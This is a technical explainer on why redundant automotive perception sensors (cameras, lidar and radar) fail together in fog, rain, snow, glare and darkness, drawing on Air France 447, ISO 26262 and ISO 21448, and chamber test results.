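# Weather, Lighting and Dirty Sensors as Common Causes of Failure in Machine Perception

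## Why redundant sensors can fail together

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns measurements of light, laser echoes or radio waves into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "lane free". Driver-assistance systems, driverless taxis, delivery robots and drones all depend on it. A perception channel is one path from a sensor through its software to such a statement. Every channel makes mistakes, so designers usually add redundancy by giving a machine several channels for the same task, expecting that when one misses a pedestrian, another will not. Aviation has relied on redundancy for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines it as "more than one independent means for accomplishing a given function".

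Two channels can back each other up only to the extent that they fail independently, and in bad weather they rarely do. A fog bank, a low sun or a film of road salt can reach every sensor on a vehicle within the same second. The failure of two or more channels because of a single event or condition is called a common-cause failure. The FAA's definition of a "single failure" includes any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent of one another, so three sensors disabled by one cloud count as one failure. The FAA tells designers to assume that single failures will happen, however improbable, and to make sure that none is catastrophic.

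### Air France flight 447

The standard example of redundant sensors failing together is an aircraft accident that involved no cameras or neural networks. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigator, described the sequence of events in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

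An aircraft calculates its airspeed from the total pressure of the oncoming air, which it measures through a forward-facing tube called a Pitot probe, and the static pressure of the surrounding air. For redundancy, the A330 had three identical Pitot probes, one each for the captain's instruments, the first officer's instruments and the standby set. Each probe fed a separate speed calculation and had its own computer to control its heating.

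All three probes, however, flew through the same cloud. At high altitude, ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, so no frost builds up there, but some enter the mouth of the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they block the tube. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, so the calculated speed falls too. In the BEA's worked example, an aircraft flying at 272 knots shows a speed of 97 knots. Once the crystals thin out, the blockage melts and the reading recovers, generally after a minute or two.

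On flight 447, the measured airspeeds began to disagree at 2:10 a.m. The BEA's investigators concluded that this was "likely" because ice crystals had blocked the probes. The captain's side showed a wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54, and the first officer's side for up to 61. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted to a mode with fewer protections. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall and never understood that it was stalling. The blocked probes started the accident, but much of the BEA's report concerns why the crew did not recover, including their training, the cockpit displays and their surprise.

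The case is useful here because nothing had broken. The investigators found no malfunction in the heating computers, and the probes met requirements stricter than the certification standard, but the cloud held more ice than the design could handle.

The A330's flight-control computers used the median of the three speeds. If one strayed too far from the other two, they dropped it and averaged the remaining pair, and if that pair then disagreed, they rejected both. This works well against one bad probe, but if two probes iced up in the same way, the computers would drop the healthy one. A second check triggered the change of control mode if the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second. This check compares the reading with how fast an airliner can plausibly slow down, so it does not depend on the probes disagreeing.

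ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the main automotive standard on electronic faults, known as ISO 26262, gives a simple example of the same problem. A system has two temperature sensors and registers a fault when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift by the same amount, the difference stays small and the system continues to use a wrong temperature. Comparing channels detects only disagreement, so it can miss errors that have a shared cause.

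### What each sensor measures

A camera is a passive sensor, so it needs light from a source such as the sun, a street lamp or the vehicle's own headlamps. Its lens focuses that light onto a grid of pixels, and each pixel measures how much red, green or blue light arrives during an exposure of some milliseconds. The resulting image is detailed enough to show lane paint, brake lights and the text on a sign, but it contains no distances. Software has to infer those from the apparent size of objects or from the offset between two cameras. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes this process as computationally intensive, limited in accuracy and best at short range. Cameras also perform poorly in scenes that mix deep shadow and glare.

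A lidar measures distance by firing short pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared, and timing the echoes. An echo that returns after time *t* comes from an object at distance *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so the echo from a car 100 metres away takes about two-thirds of a microsecond. Thousands of these measurements in different directions make a three-dimensional cloud of points, often accurate to a few centimetres. A lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light, but it depends on clear air, since each pulse must cross the air twice.

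Radar works on a similar principle but uses radio waves, mostly around 77 gigahertz in cars. Their wavelength is about four millimetres, several thousand times that of visible light, which is the main reason fog affects radar so much less. Most automotive radars transmit a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter is at a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. Motion towards or away from the radar also shifts the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect), so radar measures closing speed directly. It is weaker at measuring angle, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car may merge with the car into a single echo.

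Molloy and McDermid consider it difficult, if not impossible, to interpret complex traffic with one kind of sensor, so manufacturers combine several kinds, or modalities. A designer may add a radar to measure speed, which the camera does not supply, or to find pedestrians when the camera cannot. These purposes are easy to confuse, but only the second is redundancy. A radar that cannot tell a pedestrian from a signpost provides little redundancy for detecting pedestrians, however well it measures speed.

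### From an image to a statement

The statement is usually produced from the pixels by a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs labelled images through the network, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A trained detector turns each new image into a list of boxes, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. No engineer wrote down what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no written rule to check the network against. Molloy and McDermid count this among the difficulties for traditional safety engineering.

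Simple software can detect a broken camera cable because the image disappears, but an image of fog is still a valid image. The network processes it as usual and outputs a list of detected objects in the same format. If the score of a real pedestrian falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the pedestrian's box drops off the list, which is then identical to the list for an empty road. The network has no output that means "the view is too poor to tell" unless its designers have added one.

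The scores are not a dependable warning either. A network can give a wrong class a high score, and Molloy and McDermid state that learned models are often over-confident on inputs that were rare in their training data. They cite earlier research for this rather than measuring it, so it does not establish how a particular network behaves in fog. They also distinguish several sources of uncertainty. Bad weather adds to two of them, because the data are poorer than usual and the scene may fall outside the conditions for which the developers trained the network. The software that plans the vehicle's path cannot detect either problem, because it treats the perceived scene as the truth and has nothing to compare it with. The pilots of flight 447 were warned when the autopilot disconnected, but at the higher levels of driving automation there may be no driver watching the road to warn.

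### An example system

This section uses one example vehicle throughout. It has two cameras side by side behind the windscreen, a lidar on the roof and a radar behind the front bumper. Each camera has its own separately trained network. A fusion stage combines the four channels into one account of the surroundings, and the vehicle must detect a pedestrian ahead in time to stop.

| Channel | Position | Source of the signal | Shared with other channels |
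|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A and its network | Behind the windscreen | Light from outside or from the headlamps | Windscreen, wipers and lighting with camera B; perhaps similar training images |
| Camera B and its network | Beside camera A | The same | The same, with camera A |
| Lidar | Roof | Its own infrared pulses | The air ahead, with every channel |
| Radar | Behind the front bumper | Its own radio waves | The air ahead, with every channel |

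This vehicle's redundancy depends on what goes wrong. The parts list suggests four channels, and if a connector comes loose on one camera, three remain. If mud smears the glass in front of both lenses, the two cameras count as one channel. In heavy snowfall, redundancy depends on how far each sensor can still detect a person, which the parts list doesn't show. A safety case that claims "four independent channels" without naming the condition therefore overstates the redundancy.

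### Two standards and the space between them

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization each cover part of this subject for road vehicles. The older one, ISO 26262, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause, inside or outside those elements. If one element's failure causes another to fail, that is a cascading failure. Both are types of dependent failure. *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a manual from the software maker Ansys, defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. Part 9 of ISO 26262 sets requirements for analysing them.

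ISO 26262 does not cover fog, although fog seems to fit the definition of a common cause because it is a single external cause that affects several elements. The standard deals with hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, and Part 9 expressly excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. A camera that produces a grey image in fog is performing nominally. The standard does cover a power supply failure that disables both cameras, and a burnt-out windscreen heater.

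ISO (2022) published a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise in systems free of such faults. The causes it lists include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that activates a limitation of the system, such as a sensor's limited range. The limitation then causes the vehicle to behave hazardously, either alone or together with other limitations.

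ISO calls a weakness in one element a "multiple-point functional insufficiency" if it becomes dangerous only when combined with weaknesses in other elements, when one or more triggering conditions activate them. Two cameras and a lidar that all lose range in fog fit this definition. The term can mislead a hurried analyst, because "multiple-point" suggests that several unlikely events must coincide, when fog alone can impair all three sensors at once.

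The boundary between the two standards is less clear than their scopes suggest. Ice on a lidar cover, for example, is the consequence of a fault if the heater has failed. If the heater works but cannot keep the cover clear, as with the probes of flight 447, the ice is a triggering condition. The lidar is equally blocked in both cases. ISO describes the two standards as complementary, and its overview of which standard covers which cause lists weather under both.

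Two teams are therefore formally responsible for fog, and each can assume that the other is dealing with it. In a hypothetical analysis of the example system, the functional-safety team, working to ISO 26262, checks whether the four channels are independent. It finds a shared power supply and a shared software library and fixes both. It correctly notes that fog is not a fault and leaves it to the team working to ISO 21448. That team assesses the vehicle sensor by sensor. It writes that fog shortens the range of the cameras, but that the lidar and radar provide redundancy. It then writes that fog shortens the range of the lidar, but that the cameras and radar provide redundancy. Both statements rely on the independence that the first team demonstrated only for faults. Every statement in the two analyses is defensible, but neither team has worked out how fog affects all four channels at once.

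Neither standard calls for this way of working, and a project can avoid it by making one person responsible for shared conditions. It is hard to judge from outside how often real projects have this gap, because manufacturers rarely publish these analyses. The wording of the standards may also change. A new vocabulary for ISO 26262 was at the working-draft stage in March 2026, and ISO began work on a new draft of ISO 21448 that July.

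### Starting from the event

Aircraft engineers look for shared causes of failure with common-cause analysis, which has three parts. Zonal analysis looks at equipment that sits close together, and common mode analysis looks for shared weaknesses in design, manufacture or maintenance. Particular risks analysis covers events that originate outside the systems under study and can affect several of them at once, such as a bird strike, lightning, hail or fragments from a disintegrating engine. In 1989, for example, an engine broke apart on a DC-10 and disabled all three of its separate hydraulic systems.

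The analyst picks one external event, such as fog, and traces its effects through the whole system, regardless of which team owns which part. The FAA's list of external events, which designers have to take into account when they assess a failure, already includes atmospheric conditions such as icing and gusts. Analysts who work component by component list fog separately under each sensor, and each time they can name another sensor as the backup. Starting with fog puts all the sensors under a single entry, which shows that none is left to serve as the backup.

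Road-vehicle teams can use this order of work with one adjustment. Particular risks analysis mostly concerns damage, such as whether a hydraulic line survives being hit by a fragment, but fog impairs sensors temporarily without damaging them. The analyst therefore has to determine how far away each channel in the example system can still detect a pedestrian in fog of a given density, and compare that distance with the vehicle's stopping distance.

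## How fog, rain, snow, glare and darkness affect each sensor

Weather can weaken the signal a sensor receives or add false signal. A pedestrian may fade into grey in a camera image, or a lidar echo may become too weak to register. Raindrops can reflect enough of a radar's power to look like an obstacle. Lost signal tends to lead to a collision because the vehicle drives on, while false signal tends to lead to needless braking. Filtering out doubtful points can reduce needless braking, but it may also remove points that came from a pedestrian.

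Whether a condition affects a sensor depends largely on the size of the particles in the air compared with the sensor's wavelength. Fog is the clearest example, and its effects are the easiest to calculate.

### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets between about 1 and 40 micrometres across. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so light falls off exponentially with distance. The fraction *T* that survives a path of *d* metres is

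*T* = exp(−*αd*)

where *α* is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light from a beam.

Weather services describe fog by its visibility, *V*. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes, uses a common definition of visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Setting exp(−*αV*) to 0.05 gives an extinction coefficient *α* of ln(20)/*V*, or about 3/*V*, so a visibility of 50 metres corresponds to about 0.06 per metre. Some older work uses a 2% threshold, which changes the 3 to 3.9 and gives the same fog a visibility of 65 metres. Anyone comparing two test reports should therefore check which threshold each one uses.

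In a camera image, fog does both kinds of harm at once. It removes light that comes from the pedestrian and replaces it with daylight that the droplets scatter into the lens. Koschmieder's law combines the two effects:

*I* = *J* exp(−*αd*) + *A*(1 − exp(−*αd*))

Here *I* is the brightness that the camera records, *J* is the object's brightness in clear air and *A* is the brightness of the fog. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 20, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the fog behind it has a brightness of 200. Without fog in between, the two would differ by 180 levels. At 50 metres, in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the camera records the coat at 191, and the difference is 9 levels. Software can amplify that difference, but it amplifies the camera's noise by the same factor.

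A lidar pulse travels through the fog to the target and back, which doubles the exponent in the formula for signal loss. In fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre, the echo from a target 50 metres away returns at exp(−2 × 0.06 × 50), or about 0.25%, of its clear-air strength.

Radar engineers measure losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the power, a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it, and losses along a path add up. The standard formula for fog is in *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), recommendation P.840 of the UN's International Telecommunication Union. It multiplies the mass of liquid water per cubic metre of air by a coefficient that depends on frequency and temperature. Thick fog, with a visibility of around 50 metres, holds about 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre. For this fog, the formula gives a loss of about 1.6 dB per kilometre at 77 gigahertz and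 10 °C. A radar signal therefore loses 0.16 dB travelling to an object 50 metres away and back, while a lidar signal loses 26 dB over the same path.

The following table shows how much signal remains in this fog, compared with clear air at the same distance.

| Distance to object | Contrast in the camera image | Lidar echo | Radar echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% | 99% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% | 98% |
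| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 96% |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 93% |

Cameras and lidars fail together in fog because of the size of the droplets. Visible light has wavelengths of 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, and automotive lidars mostly work at 0.905 or 1.55 micrometres. Most droplets in thick fog are several times larger than this, so they remove light roughly in proportion to their cross-section at all these wavelengths. The extinction coefficient is therefore almost the same for a near-infrared lidar as for a camera. Radar waves are about four millimetres long, a hundred times the width of even the largest fog droplets, and pass through with almost no scattering. Most of the small loss comes from absorption in the water.

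Haze particles are often smaller than a micrometre, so near-infrared light passes through haze more easily than visible light does. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, rated the effect of each condition on each sensor from 0 (negligible) to 5 (severe). They gave haze a 3 for cameras but only a 1 for lidar, and gave fog with visibility below 500 metres a 4 for both. The ratings are the survey's judgements rather than measurements, but lidar's lower score for haze is consistent with its use of near-infrared light.

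#### From signal strength to detection range

The percentages in the table do not translate directly into range. Even in clear air, a lidar echo weakens with the square of the distance, so at short range there is strength to spare. Suppose that a lidar can just detect a pedestrian at a distance *R*₀ in clear air. In fog, the limit moves in to the distance *R* at which

*R*² exp(2*αR*) = *R*₀²

For a clear-air range of 120 metres and a visibility of 50 metres, *R* is about 26 metres. Raising the clear-air range to 200 metres takes nearly three times the pulse energy if nothing else changes, but increases *R* to only 31 metres. A stronger laser helps little in fog because the attenuation grows exponentially with distance.

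A vehicle that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 31 metres from 60 km/h. The lidar with the 26-metre range would therefore detect the pedestrian in time at 50 km/h but not at 60 km/h.

Chamber measurements agree closely with this rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues report tests of lidars in the weather chamber of the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI). In fog with a visibility of 17 metres, the lidars could detect a person only 13 metres ahead, with very few points to recognise one by. At a visibility of 162 metres, the distance was 47 metres. The equation gives 13 and 49 metres for a lidar with an assumed clear-air range of 120 metres. The close agreement is partly luck, since an assumed range of 200 metres would give 15 and 63 metres.

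Sensors have improved since then, but apparently not enough. Ritter (2025) compared tests from 2016 and 2024 and found that conventional sensors degraded strongly in both. The same talk, given at a lidar conference in November 2025, showed a bad-weather scene in which neither the lidar nor the conventional camera could detect pedestrians about 30 metres from the vehicle. Only a thermal camera or a gated camera showed them. A gated camera emits a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which keeps out most of the light reflected by nearby fog. For a vehicle that relies only on conventional cameras and lidar, such a pedestrian is a joint miss, an object that every redundant channel fails to detect at the same time.

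#### False points in fog

Fog droplets just in front of a lidar reflect part of each pulse straight back, and because they are so close, this reflection can be stronger than the echo from a car. When it is, the lidar in the simulation used by Panwar and colleagues records a false point in the fog instead of the point on the car.

Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested a lidar, a radar and a camera in fog in a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They reduced visibility to about 8 metres and had a car approach from 20 metres away. The fog appeared in the lidar data as a ring of points around the sensor, and the number of points on the ground fell from about 14,000 in dry air to about 2,000. The camera's detector gave the car normal scores only at short distances. The radar detected the car throughout, with slightly fewer points than in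 dry air.

Software can recognise and delete the ring, but this does not recover the echoes that the fog replaced. The deleted directions are left empty, as they would be over open road. Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, and Zhang and colleagues note that in thickening fog the last echo matches the clear-weather scene more closely. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber and examined how much such internal settings could help. *Reading the Fog* (2026) instead uses the nearby false points to estimate how far the lidar can still detect objects.

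Smoke affects sensors much as fog does. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a survey of newer radars that also measure height, ranks lidar as the sensor most affected by fog and smoke. Zhang and colleagues give both camera and lidar the worst rating in dense smoke or mist. Under either assessment, camera and lidar are poor backups for each other in these conditions.

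### Rain

Drivers can see much further through heavy rain than through thick fog, even when the rain holds as much water per cubic metre. Raindrops are about 0.5 to 5 millimetres wide, and large drops block less light for their weight than small ones. Splitting a one-millimetre drop into fog droplets a hundredth as wide would produce a million droplets with a hundred times the total cross-section.

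Radar fares worse, because raindrops are about as large as its wavelength and scatter it strongly. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), recommendation P.838, gives the loss per kilometre as

*γ* = *kR*^*a*

where *R* is now the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 77 gigahertz, for horizontally polarised waves, *k* is 1.132 and *a* is 0.7177. Rain of 25 mm/h then costs about 11 dB per kilometre and rain of 100 mm/h about 31 dB. To an object 50 metres away and back, the losses are 1.1 and 3.1 dB, and the second figure means that about half the power is gone.

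Rain shortens a radar's range less than the loss of signal might suggest, because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a small reduction in distance offsets a large loss. A radar that can just detect a pedestrian at 100 metres in dry air would detect one at about 89 metres in rain falling at 25 mm/h, and at about 76 metres at 100 mm/h. These figures include only the signal lost in the air, not the effects of water on the radar's cover or reflections from the rain itself.

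The gap between lidar and radar is much narrower in rain than in fog. Thick fog weakens light by about 260 dB per kilometre and radar by 1.6. Zhang and colleagues put the loss for a 905-nanometre lidar at about 35 dB per kilometre when visibility is below 500 metres, and the loss for radar at about 10 dB in heavy rain. Those two figures allow only a rough comparison, because one is for a given visibility and the other for a rain rate. Still, radar loses much more signal in heavy rain than in thick fog.

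Simulated data can hide the effect of heavy rain on radar. Panwar and colleagues leave the radar data in their foggy scenes unaltered, which the ITU's fog formula supports. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) does the same for both fog and rain, on the grounds that radar is robust and that nobody has validated a model of how it degrades. That is reasonable when the alternative is to invent an effect. But because such data assumes that weather doesn't affect radar, a fusion system's good results on it are no evidence that a real radar would work well in heavy rain.

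#### False signals in rain

Sezgin and colleagues also ran their tests in artificial rain of 16 and 98 mm/h. The radar produced false detections from raindrops out to about 5 metres in the lighter rain and 11 metres in the heavier. Its software merged these false detections with those of stationary objects nearby, which blurs the outline of anything close to the bumper. The radar still detected the test car in both, though with the fewest points in the heavier rain. Pedestrians are harder to detect because their echo is weak. Zhang and colleagues describe simulations in which reflections from heavy rain interfered noticeably with that echo, although the effect stayed modest at 100 mm/h.

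The lidar detected raindrops just in front of it, and its count of ground points fell from 14,000 to about 8,000. Puddles also reduce the number of ground points because they reflect the pulses forwards, away from the sensor. In a camera image, a falling drop leaves a pale streak because it moves several centimetres during the exposure, and distant drops together lower contrast as thin fog does. Drops that settle on the windscreen can degrade the image more than either the streaks or the loss of contrast.

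#### Measurements under moving traffic

For *The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance*, Li, Bamminger and colleagues (2023) drove a car with a camera, a radar and a 16-beam lidar through a 100-metre outdoor rain plant in Austria. They ran seven manoeuvres, such as following another car or having one cut in ahead, at two speeds, with three repetitions. The track had good artificial lighting at night. The table gives each sensor's average error, in centimetres, in measuring the sideways position of other cars.

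| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1.9 | 45.3 | 1.5 |
| Day, wet road without rain | 11.1 | 43.9 | 2.1 |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 1.0 | 47.2 | 4.6 |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 3.0 | 50.7 | 7.3 |
| Night, dry | 6.4 | 45.8 | 3.5 |
| Night, 25 mm/h | 8.8 | 54.5 | 6.3 |

The lidar's error grew almost fivefold in heavy rain, but only to seven centimetres, which is too small to affect most manoeuvres. Daytime rain barely affected the camera while the wipers were running. The radar was steady but much less precise than the other two sensors in every condition. These results cover only position errors for cars that the sensors detected at close range. They don't measure how often a sensor missed a car, or at what distance it would stop detecting a pedestrian.

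The JARI tests give more direct evidence on range in rain. Zhang and colleagues report that the lidars detected the test objects 24 metres away in rain of both 30 and 80 mm/h, and that the main difference between the two rates was the amount of noise. Most of the lidars also registered the sprinkler water as vertical cylinders, an artefact of the test chamber that would not occur on a road.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected calibration results from two European facilities, both of which produced less rain than their settings indicated. At the outdoor rain field in Ingolstadt, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. At the Cerema chamber in France, settings of 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced 39, 83 and 139 mm/h. An engineer relying on the setting could conclude that a sensor works in 50 mm/h of rain when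 it was tested in only about 31. The rain also varied within a test area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, where Xia and colleagues found one path equivalent to 11.5 mm/h of real rain and another equivalent to 8.3.

Drop size also complicates rain tests. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment at Cerema in which the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain setting rose, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and their distribution. Rain rate alone is therefore a weak basis for comparing sensors tested in different chambers. Chambers also limit the distances at which sensors can be tested. The Ingolstadt fog area is 65 metres long, according to *Fog system*, a description by THI, the university that runs it, and is therefore too short to test whether a sensor still works at 100 metres.

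### Snow

Snowflakes are large, reflective and slow to fall. Lidar detects each nearby flake as a small target, so snowfall produces false points around the vehicle and blocks the view beyond. In camera images, nearby flakes appear as bright blobs that break up the outlines of objects, and distant flakes lower the contrast. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and kerbs even after the sky clears.

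Traffic worsens the effect of snow on lidar by whirling it up. Zhang and colleagues describe road tests in Finland and Sweden in which snow raised by a leading car and by the test car itself left empty areas in the lidar data, both ahead of the test car and behind it. They also searched Canadian recordings and found similar gaps on a paved road with no car directly in front. Flakes or meltwater on the lidar's window could also explain those gaps, so it is unclear how much the whirling snow contributed. A gap ahead is more dangerous than one behind because the vehicle may need to brake for something in it.

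Radar loses little signal in snow. Zhang and colleagues estimate a loss of about 6 dB per kilometre in snowfall equivalent to 10 mm of water per hour, or 0.6 dB over the 100-metre round trip to an object 50 metres away. Wet snow weakens the signal more than dry snow because it absorbs more of the wave and its flakes are larger.

Zhang and colleagues list minimum operating temperatures for typical products of −20 °C for lidars and ordinary cameras, and −40 °C for radars. At −25 °C, a vehicle's cameras and lidar could therefore both be outside their specifications, even without snow. Temperature also shifts a lidar's timing. Between −20 and +60 °C, the delay can grow by 6.8 nanoseconds, enough to misplace an object by a metre.

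### Glare and low sun

A camera pixel collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during the exposure. Once the pixel is full, or saturated, it reads pure white no matter how much more light arrives. A signal smaller than the pixel's own noise is indistinguishable from black. The ratio between these two limits is the camera's dynamic range.

The sun can be tens of thousands of times brighter than the road it shines on. If the camera shortens its exposure to keep the sky from saturating, a pedestrian in shadow appears black. If it lengthens the exposure to show the pedestrian, the white area around the sun spreads over more of the road. Cameras with a high dynamic range combine several exposures or pixels of different sensitivity, and Zhang and colleagues think they largely solve the problem of sudden brightness changes at the end of a tunnel. They help less with direct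 sun, because some of its light scatters inside the windscreen and lens, adding a pale haze that reduces contrast across the whole image before the light reaches the sensor.

A low sun ahead affects both cameras of the example vehicle in the same way. Their separate networks offer little protection, because neither network can recover what the pixels did not record. Oncoming headlamps have the same effect at night. The failures Ritter listed for a stereo camera include pedestrians who became invisible beside a blinding headlamp.

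Sunlight reaches a lidar too, but as noise. The receiver looks through a filter that passes only a narrow band around the laser's wavelength, and the sun emits light in that band as well. If *S* photons from the echo and *B* photons from sunlight arrive in the same short interval, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

SNR = *S*/√(*S* + *B*)

since photon counts fluctuate by about the square root of their number. An echo of 100 photons has a ratio of 10 in darkness. With 900 photons of sunlight, the ratio falls to about 3. As *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) explains, a lidar's maximum range depends on this ratio. Where sunlight is the main source of noise, range falls only with its fourth root, so sixteen times as much sunlight halves the range.

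In the JARI chamber, a lamp producing 200,000 lux, about twice full daylight, reduced visibility almost to zero for a camera facing it almost directly and left a large black area around the lamp in the lidar data. Zhang and colleagues rate the effect of strong light as severe for cameras, slight for lidar and negligible for radar. The lidar rating seems fair for the whole field of view, but when a vehicle drives into a sunset, the black area covers the road ahead, where the vehicle most needs lidar as a backup.

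### Darkness

In the dark, a camera receives too few photons. The count at a pixel that receives 10,000 photons fluctuates randomly by about 100, or 1%. At 100 photons, the fluctuation is about 10, or 10%, and the electronics add more noise. The difference in brightness between a dark coat and a dark hedge behind it may be smaller than this noise.

In the dark, a camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but this blurs moving objects. During a 30-millisecond exposure, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 40 centimetres and a walking pedestrian about 4. Sezgin and colleagues got their least sharp images at night, and they suggest one reason is that the camera lengthened its exposure automatically. Their detector often missed the car in the dark hall, where the only light came from the car itself, even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes.

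Newer cameras also perform worse at night. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested a current production-grade camera and radar against the 2026 protocol of Europe's main car-safety rating programme. The protocol repeats standard crash-avoidance tests under varied conditions. Night-time lighting had the largest effect of the variations they could run on a proving ground. The camera detected the target car less often and measured its distance and speed less accurately, while the radar showed no significant change. They did not test rain or fog, which the programme assesses on public roads.

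Lidar works slightly better at night because its receiver no longer picks up sunlight. Lidar or radar backs up cameras more dependably in darkness than in any other condition covered here, while a second camera provides almost no backup in the dark.

### Conditions that arrive together

**Fog at night.** By day, light travelling from a pedestrian to a camera crosses the fog once. At night on an unlit road, the light comes from the vehicle's own headlamps and crosses the fog twice, as a lidar pulse does. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away falls to 0.25% of its clear-air level, compared with 5% by day. The headlamps also light up the fog nearest the vehicle, which adds glare. Sezgin and colleagues' brightest night images were those taken in fog, because the droplets spread the light of the approaching car across much of the frame.

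**Low sun in mist.** In mist with a visibility of 500 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps about 74% of their clear-air contrast under even light. But droplets scatter most light forwards, so mist in the direction of a low sun can be far brighter than the objects behind it. If it is ten times as bright, Koschmieder's law leaves the pedestrian about 22% of the clear-air contrast, measured against the average brightness of that part of the image. In the same mist, the lidar's echo drops to 55% of its clear-air strength while its receiver faces the sun. A test programme that covers mist and low sun separately could pass both sensors and miss this case.

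At night, a wet road can hide lane markings from cameras and lidar at the same time. A dry road scatters headlamp light in all directions, so some of it returns to the camera. A wet road reflects most of the light forward, so the surface and its markings look dark, while oncoming headlamps create bright reflections. It also reflects lidar pulses, and many never return to the sensor. Some bounce from the road to another object and back, which makes the lidar record a false copy of that object below the road surface. Radar cannot find the markings instead, because it does not detect paint.

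The camera tested by Li and colleagues had its largest average error by day on a wet road with no rain falling, which they attribute to reflections and glare. It had the most outlying errors at night in rain of 25 mm/h, with 265 compared with 173 in the same rain by day. Outlying errors also rose from 109 to 196 for the radar and from 131 to 227 for the lidar. Darkness is unlikely to explain these two increases, because neither sensor depends on ambient light. The experiment does not establish the cause, but differences between the day and night runs, such as wind in the rain plant, may account for part of the rise in all three sensors.

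### Which sensors fail together

The table combines the calculations and measurements above. It assumes clean sensors and covers effects in the air and on the road. "Both cameras" means the example vehicle's two cameras. The last column lists each pair of sensors for which the condition can seriously shorten the range of both or remove the same information from both.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Pairs that fail together |
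|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog, visibility about 50 m | Severe loss of contrast | Severe loss; false points nearby | Almost no loss | Both cameras; camera and lidar |
| Thick fog at night | Severe; headlamp light crosses the fog twice | As by day | Almost no loss | Both cameras; camera and lidar |
| Haze | Moderate loss of contrast | Minor loss | No noticeable loss | Both cameras |
| Heavy rain, about 25 mm/h | Streaks and lower contrast | Weaker echoes; false points nearby | About a tenth of range lost; false returns nearby | Both cameras; camera and lidar in part |
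| Extreme rain, about 100 mm/h | Serious loss of contrast | Serious loss; many false points | About a quarter of range lost; false returns to about 11 m | Both cameras; camera and lidar; radar with either in part |
| Snowfall with whirling snow | Broken outlines; hidden lane markings | Severe; gaps ahead and behind | Slight loss, more in wet snow | Both cameras; camera and lidar |
| Low sun ahead | Severe; saturation and veiling glare | Slight overall, serious close to the sun's direction | None | Both cameras; camera and lidar close to the sun's direction |
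| Low sun in mist | Severe, even in thin mist | Moderate; weaker echoes and more noise | Almost no loss | Both cameras; camera and lidar |
| Darkness, unlit road | Severe beyond the headlamps | None | None | Both cameras |
| Wet road at night | Dark surface, bright reflections | Lost ground points; ghosts below the road | Little change, but never detects lane paint | Both cameras; camera and lidar for lane markings |

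## Water, dirt and ice on lenses and sensor covers

Dirty water that lorries throw onto a windscreen can dry there and stay for days, whereas a shower passes in minutes. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) distinguish a film on the sensor's surface from rain, snow or dust in the air beyond it. The amount of contamination depends on where a sensor sits, so a radar behind the bumper may collect slush while a lidar on the roof stays clean. According to *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), a paper on dirty camera lenses, the main difference between a dirty lens and bad weather is that the lens can be cleaned.

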